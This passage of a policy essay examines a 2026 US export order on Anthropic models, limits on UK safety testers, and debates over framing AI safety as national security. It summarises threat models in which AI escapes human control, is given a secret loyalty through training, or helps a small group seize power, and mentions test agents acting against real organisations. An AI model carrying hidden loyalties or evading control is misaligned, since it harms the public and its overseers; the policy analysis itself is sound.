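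The letter took the broadest of these positions. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the advice was still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and the bill would be unnecessary if the law already covered remote access. Rozenshtein still found the letter's legal basis plausible, and firmer than the Pentagon's case for blacklisting Anthropic earlier in the year.

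Lutnick ended the controls because BIS had reassessed "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that he lacked the power to impose them, so a later secretary could send the same letter to another company.

### What happened to safety research

The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness. Anthropic still trained a new filter before the end of June, and says it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The order may have slowed the repair, but it did not prevent it. Rozenshtein also feared that American companies would struggle to recruit foreign researchers, but the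 order lasted less than three weeks, which is hardly long enough to show whether he was right.

Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. The shutdown then stopped independent researchers of every nationality from testing the public version. Anthropic's account credits CAISI with testing the repaired safeguards and mentions no foreign tester. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, predicts a longer-term problem, because independent evaluators need deeper access as models improve and nobody has agreed how much access is enough.

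The harm to universities is feared rather than documented. Suppose a Brazilian doctoral student in Boston is testing whether Fable 5 deceives its users. Under the June letter, her American supervisor could have run the experiment but she could not. In practice neither could, because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. If companies learn to check nationality, a future order could shut her out while her supervisor continues. The exemptions of 26 June would not have helped her, since Anthropic described the approved users as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

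In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. This forecast is sensible because a fault in a model sold worldwide affects users in every country.

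Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to respond by building their own systems. They compare the order with American control of GPS. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it the GPS signal. Frontier models are harder to duplicate, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Foreign researchers may instead turn to models that anyone can download, which no government can switch off. They would then learn less about the closed models that many people use.

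### The request to keep models from British testers

The White House later limited British access without using export law. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, all American. UK AISI did not get to test it before release, although similar American organisations did, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

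On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also noted that the developers were American and called the request standing policy for new frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request.

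Anthropic appears to have complied, at least for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but neither company confirmed this.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal does not require them to share, so British access again depends on the companies.

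The official described a standing policy, but that fits poorly with the events of June, when UK AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A short American head start has some merit, because every extra copy of an unreleased model gives thieves another chance to steal it. Testing also carries risks, as UK AISI's accident in 2026 showed, when AI agents it was testing acted against real organisations. But once a model is on sale, keeping it from British testers protects very little. They could presumably buy the public version, though they would not have the versions with weaker safeguards that testers need to find out what a model can do.

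### Protecting the public or keeping an American lead

The best evidence that the June order was meant to protect the public is an administration official's statement to Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). A pause would have covered Americans too. On this account, officials restricted access by nationality because export law was the tool they had, not because they thought only foreigners were dangerous. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

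Other evidence points to national advantage. The same official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. The American government therefore ended the month better placed to study Anthropic's models, while foreign partners were still waiting.

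A hospital in Toronto may run the same software as one in Ohio, with the same flaws. If Mythos 5 can find those flaws, defenders at both hospitals need it, and attackers anywhere can threaten both. Giving American defenders access first is reasonable for a few weeks if they share the fixes. Keeping Canadian defenders out for longer would not protect anyone in Ohio unless the Canadians were likely to leak the model.

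Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and the administration reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar capabilities. Yet Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI in the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic, on the official's account, had refused to pause. That may explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a legal order, but it does not rule out retaliation.

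The order mainly protected American government systems and infrastructure. It gave people abroad some indirect protection against hostile spies, but took a defensive tool away from them. It addressed foreign military intelligence using AI for cyber attacks and left misuse by Americans to Anthropic's safeguards, although an American criminal could cause the same damage.

Lutnick decided who could use the models. Anthropic still decided how they behaved, but the government gained some influence over that too, because Anthropic trained the new filter to meet officials' concerns. The filter also blocked more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approved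 releases and called participation voluntary.

The order included no procedure for a foreign safety institute to keep working, although the exemptions of 26 June show that officials could have written one. The government and Anthropic saw the Amazon report, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's summary and on letters that reporters obtained. One of those letters, described by DW, said Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and deal with them.

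## Arguments for and against treating AI safety as a security matter

The June 2026 export order, the classified cyber benchmark and the Pentagon's label for Anthropic all depended on the claim that frontier AI is a matter of national security. People use that claim to argue for opposite policies. Amazon used it in 2025 to ask for open markets. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses it to argue for strict rules, under which a company would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and report any later incidents to a government agency. Each argument below therefore needs to be assessed separately, based on the threat it concerns and the government action it supports.

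### Dangers that states and people share

The fullest case for a "national security lens" comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue roughly as follows:

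1. The gravest dangers of AI are rival states, terrorists and systems that escape human control.
2. Each of these threatens the survival of states as well as people.
3. States already have methods for handling such dangers, developed for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
4. Governments should therefore adapt those methods to advanced AI.

One method is deterrence. If a state sought AI dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project, for instance by secretly corrupting a training run or, at worst, by bombing a data centre. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Another method is nonproliferation, which would include tracking advanced chips so that smugglers could not sell them to terrorists.

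The argument is strong for terrorism and loss of control, and security professionals seem to take both seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a 2026 survey of 111 of them, in which 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States and a third expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. The sample was small, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

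The argument is weaker for rival states. Preventing a war between great powers would help everyone, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want the "broader Western world" to stay at the forefront and recommend adopting AI-enabled weapons. A Western lead may be good for Western states, but Chinese or Brazilian citizens would not automatically benefit from it.

A country can still protect foreigners without meaning to. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a government that fears biological weapons and makes its AI developers limit what their models can do in biology. Even a measure aimed at a rival can have this effect. If American companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. But some measures don't help people abroad, such as the June export order, which denied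 them a defensive tool.

### Money, authority and secret knowledge

Another argument for the security framing is that security agencies should do AI safety work because they have the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst dangers, the legal power to act on the results, and the money for both. Britain's technology department made the point about knowledge in 2023, when it said that only governments could run tests on national security questions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that it is easier to mobilize an existing state apparatus than to start an international effort.

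The word "security" also gets politicians' attention. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an "open secret" that almost any proposal can get through Washington if its backers mention China.

The point about knowledge is the most convincing, since ordinary testers cannot lawfully learn the right answers about warhead design. The point about authority is true but supports both sides. Howard Lutnick's export letter took effect at once, but it also locked out Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The point about money is the weakest, since the American testing centre has a national security mandate but only a fraction of the budget of UK AISI, which has a broader programme.

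This is a good argument for having security agencies run particular tests, as when Anthropic relied on the NNSA to test its models for nuclear risks. It does not show that these agencies should decide what the whole AI safety effort covers.

### Whether a narrow remit lasts longer

Peter Kyle's view that scientists should not decide what counts as bias suggests a third argument for a security remit, although he did not make that argument himself. Political parties that disagree about fairness still agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons. If a testing body works only on problems that the parties agree about, a new government has little reason to close it.

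The American centre's history partly supports this. When Trump replaced Biden, the centre kept its weapons and cyber tests but lost its work on fairness. Yet the new administration included its staff in mass dismissals, and the centre lost two directors in 2026. The British institute kept its broad remit when a Labour government replaced a Conservative one, and Labour did not narrow it until seven months later.

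A firm legal basis may protect a testing body better than limiting the subjects it covers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no legislation created the British institute, so ministers could change its mandate by their own decision. The EU's AI Act covers far more contested subjects, but lawmakers had to pass a new regulation to amend it. These few examples cannot settle the question, but they give little support to the idea that a testing body must stop working on bias to survive.

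### Harms without an enemy

The main objection to giving AI safety institutes a security remit is that they will look for attackers and miss harms that have none, such as biased hiring or dependence on chatbots. The Center for AI Policy called Britain's renaming of its institute a sign of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and made it harder for the people affected to challenge its work.

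The problem predates the new names. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a 2022 dissertation on American AI policy, found that officials and the media paid considerable attention to ethics, but that this attention was partly superficial and tended to be absorbed into concerns about economic innovation and geopolitical competition.

Security language does not always require an enemy, however. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two kinds. Threat-based language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional measures. Risk-based language looks for the causes of possible harm and calls for continuing precautions, such as safety margins. To see which kind Americans used, they collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and labelled passages with 30 codes. Two of the government texts differed sharply:

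| Share of all labels in the text | Biden's AI order, 2023 | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| "Militarization" | 1.6% | 10.7% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. The researchers prefer the risk-based approach, which they think makes long-term cooperation easier. Their word counts come from texts they selected and cannot show what any agency later did.

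The objection fits the American mandate better than it fits UK AISI, because UK AISI kept studying chatbots' social effects after it was renamed. Harms that no adversary causes can still be studied when AI safety is treated as a security matter, but only if the institute's programme explicitly includes them or another body gets the same access to unreleased models.

### Rivalry and speed

Once officials see AI as a contest with a rival, they may prefer a fast programme to a careful one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that this would be a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own survival. They start from what supporters of a race already believe:

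1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. If so, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project, or steal its results, before it succeeded.
3. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
4. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain overwhelming power over their own country.
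5. Racing therefore endangers the state that races, and rivals should agree to hold back.

Supporters of a race may reply that restraint is naive because the other side will cheat. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state:

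| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is even a 12% chance that its rival will do the same. But the payoffs are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so too.

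Another of their examples shows why a race can still happen. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. It will then build, because 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk to 5% would make restraint the better choice, provided that American officials could verify China's compliance.

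The argument depends heavily on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is doubtful because the companies that sell chatbots also build the most capable models, and inspectors would have to work out what a data centre full of similar chips was doing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes a 2022 model in which spending on safety can increase the total risk if it makes developers confident enough to deploy immature systems sooner. In the same model, closely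 matched rivals are especially dangerous.

These are good arguments against trying to win a race to superintelligence, but not against all security work. Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that a race for dominance endangers every state. They disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about the remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage, while Katzke and Futerman want a verified agreement. Security officials also do not always prefer speed. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which openly seeks AI dominance, asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model and reportedly asked Anthropic to pause one.

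The more common danger may be that officials use international rivalry to dismiss ordinary rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". For example, a lobbyist can say that a rule on biased hiring software helps China, even though the rule would hardly affect the military balance.

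### Safety standards for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lowers the armed forces' own safety standards. Engineers of dangerous systems normally start with how much harm society will accept, then test whether a specific system stays below that limit in a specific use. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed 100 deaths a year per million people. AI developers, by contrast, mostly test general abilities and cite competition with China as a reason to deploy quickly. Armies that accept those tests will therefore put soldiers and civilians at risk from systems that would fail the older standards.

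Engineers use safety integrity levels to grade how reliably a protective function works. Suppose a drone must call off its attack whenever a civilian walks into the target area, and this happens 10,000 times. At the lowest level, the drone would fail to stop between 100 and 1,000 times, and at the highest, once at most. A commander cannot tell which level the drone meets from a model's score on puzzles or exam questions. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against stated requirements rather than "vehicles" in general.

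Their example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, for military use. The task force tested capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and when its work ended, the Pentagon created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a test has to match how the system will be used. They are less convincing when they treat the dangerous capabilities of AI models as largely speculative. They wrote in early 2025, and by mid-2026 American models could carry out most of a simulated attack on a company network. Capability tests are a sensible way to detect such abilities, even though they cannot certify a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West are objecting to careless security work rather than to security as an aim. Their remedy comes largely from military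 engineering, and a defence ministry that cared only about its own troops would have reason to agree with them.

### AI loyal to a few officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a danger that a security programme could make worse. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and clerks to process arrests. If enough of them refuse, the coup can fail. If AI systems could do that work and always obeyed, a would-be dictator would need far fewer people. Concentrating advanced AI in the hands of a few officials, in the name of security, could therefore remove this check on rulers.

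They worry about three arrangements in particular. A head of state could openly fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from their argument about the race to develop superintelligence. To win, a state would have to develop it quickly and in secret, so legislators and voters would have little chance to set limits on the people who controlled it. An American victory might then destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour the security framing, also warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

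Nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI, so the argument is a forecast. It also requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely, because a ruler who still needs half of them has to worry that they will refuse orders. The danger could also come from a company's chief executive, who could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and a security agency might be the one to discover it.

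Better alignment alone would not solve the problem, because a model that reliably obeys a dictator also counts as aligned. Whom the model obeys and what it refuses to do matter more. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligent system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon could object that a system that judges its own orders may fail in battle. Limiting refusals to clearly unlawful acts, such as arresting legislators, would answer most of that objection, and outside inspectors could test for such refusals before the system went into service.

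### Objections to a broad welfare remit

Supporters of narrow security remits say a broader one would be worse, because a safety institute told to protect "welfare" could work on almost any subject. They argue that its staff would choose subjects according to their politics and might press companies to suppress opinions they dislike. Kyle's argument about bias is a mild version of this objection, and the Trump administration has made a harsher one. Its order against "woke AI" treats work on fairness as ideology, and Lutnick has complained of "censorship".

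The objection has three parts, which need different answers:

- **Vagueness.** A mandate can name its harms, as the EU does when it bans social scoring. Starr's division of labour also helps. As *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* explains, he thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave society's representatives to decide how much risk to accept. A tester can report how often a model gives poorer teenagers different careers advice without deciding how much difference is tolerable.
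- **Partisanship.** Voters are less divided than politicians' language suggests. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found Democrats and Republicans only two to six points apart on its main safety questions. But those questions were about matters such as keeping AI under human control, not bias, where the parties probably differ more. Agreement may also fade. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in three states to find out what could turn AI, which began as a bipartisan issue, into a partisan one.
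- **Censorship.** Lutnick was complaining about censorship in the name of national security, which is a reason to distrust security mandates as well. China's chatbot rules, which ban calls for subversion alongside sexist answers, show how easily a government can censor in the name of security. A body that can only test models and publish the results would be a smaller danger to free speech than one that can order changes, whatever its subject.

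Critics are right that a mandate that mentions only "welfare" or "responsible AI" is vague. But none of the three arguments is a good reason to forbid testers from measuring a specific, common harm.

### Measured effects of framing

If the security framing matters, it should change what governments fund, what scientists study, what the public supports or how states treat each other. No published study appears to have measured its effect on AI budgets, research topics or cooperation between states. Studies of public opinion, mostly in the United States, do not show that security language wins more support.

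The closest to a direct test is a randomised experiment in GovAI's 2019 *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two versions of an article warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the good of all people. A control group read no article. Everyone then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI, and with cooperating with China even if America lost some of its lead.

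The article about staying ahead had little effect. The Musk version of the warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking version had no clear effect. Since only one message had a clear effect, the result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. The result is also seven years old, and most respondents had probably never used a chatbot.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models. The gap may be due to the question format rather than the security language, because some questions made respondents choose between two policies and others asked whether they supported one. Republicans responded more favorably than Democrats to the security wordings, and 72% of Republicans backed export controls, compared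 with 61% of Democrats.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stronger method in seven countries. Respondents chose between packages of rules with different features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing but stronger for military AI, so a military subject evidently does not make the public want its own government to act alone.

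People may also be more willing to act on harms that involve no enemy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. The study did not measure how serious each danger is, but a government that drops everyday harms from its safety programme may lose public interest in the rest of it.

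Politicians may respond differently from voters. Schiff (2023) reported a field experiment that measured American state legislators' engagement by their clicks on AI policy material and their interest in a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28%, and stories increased it by 34%. An ethical framing did as well as an economic one. The study did not measure how the legislators voted.

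Public support for American leadership in AI is compatible with support for stricter rules, because people can want their country to lead and still put safety first when they have to choose. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

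Researchers could study how the security label affects budgets and research topics without running another poll. They could sort the grants and publications of several national institutes by subject, then compare trends before and after February 2025, when UK AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, with trends at institutes that kept "safety" in theirs. The label's effect on cooperation would be harder to measure, because a government that already distrusts a rival is also more likely to describe AI as a security threat.
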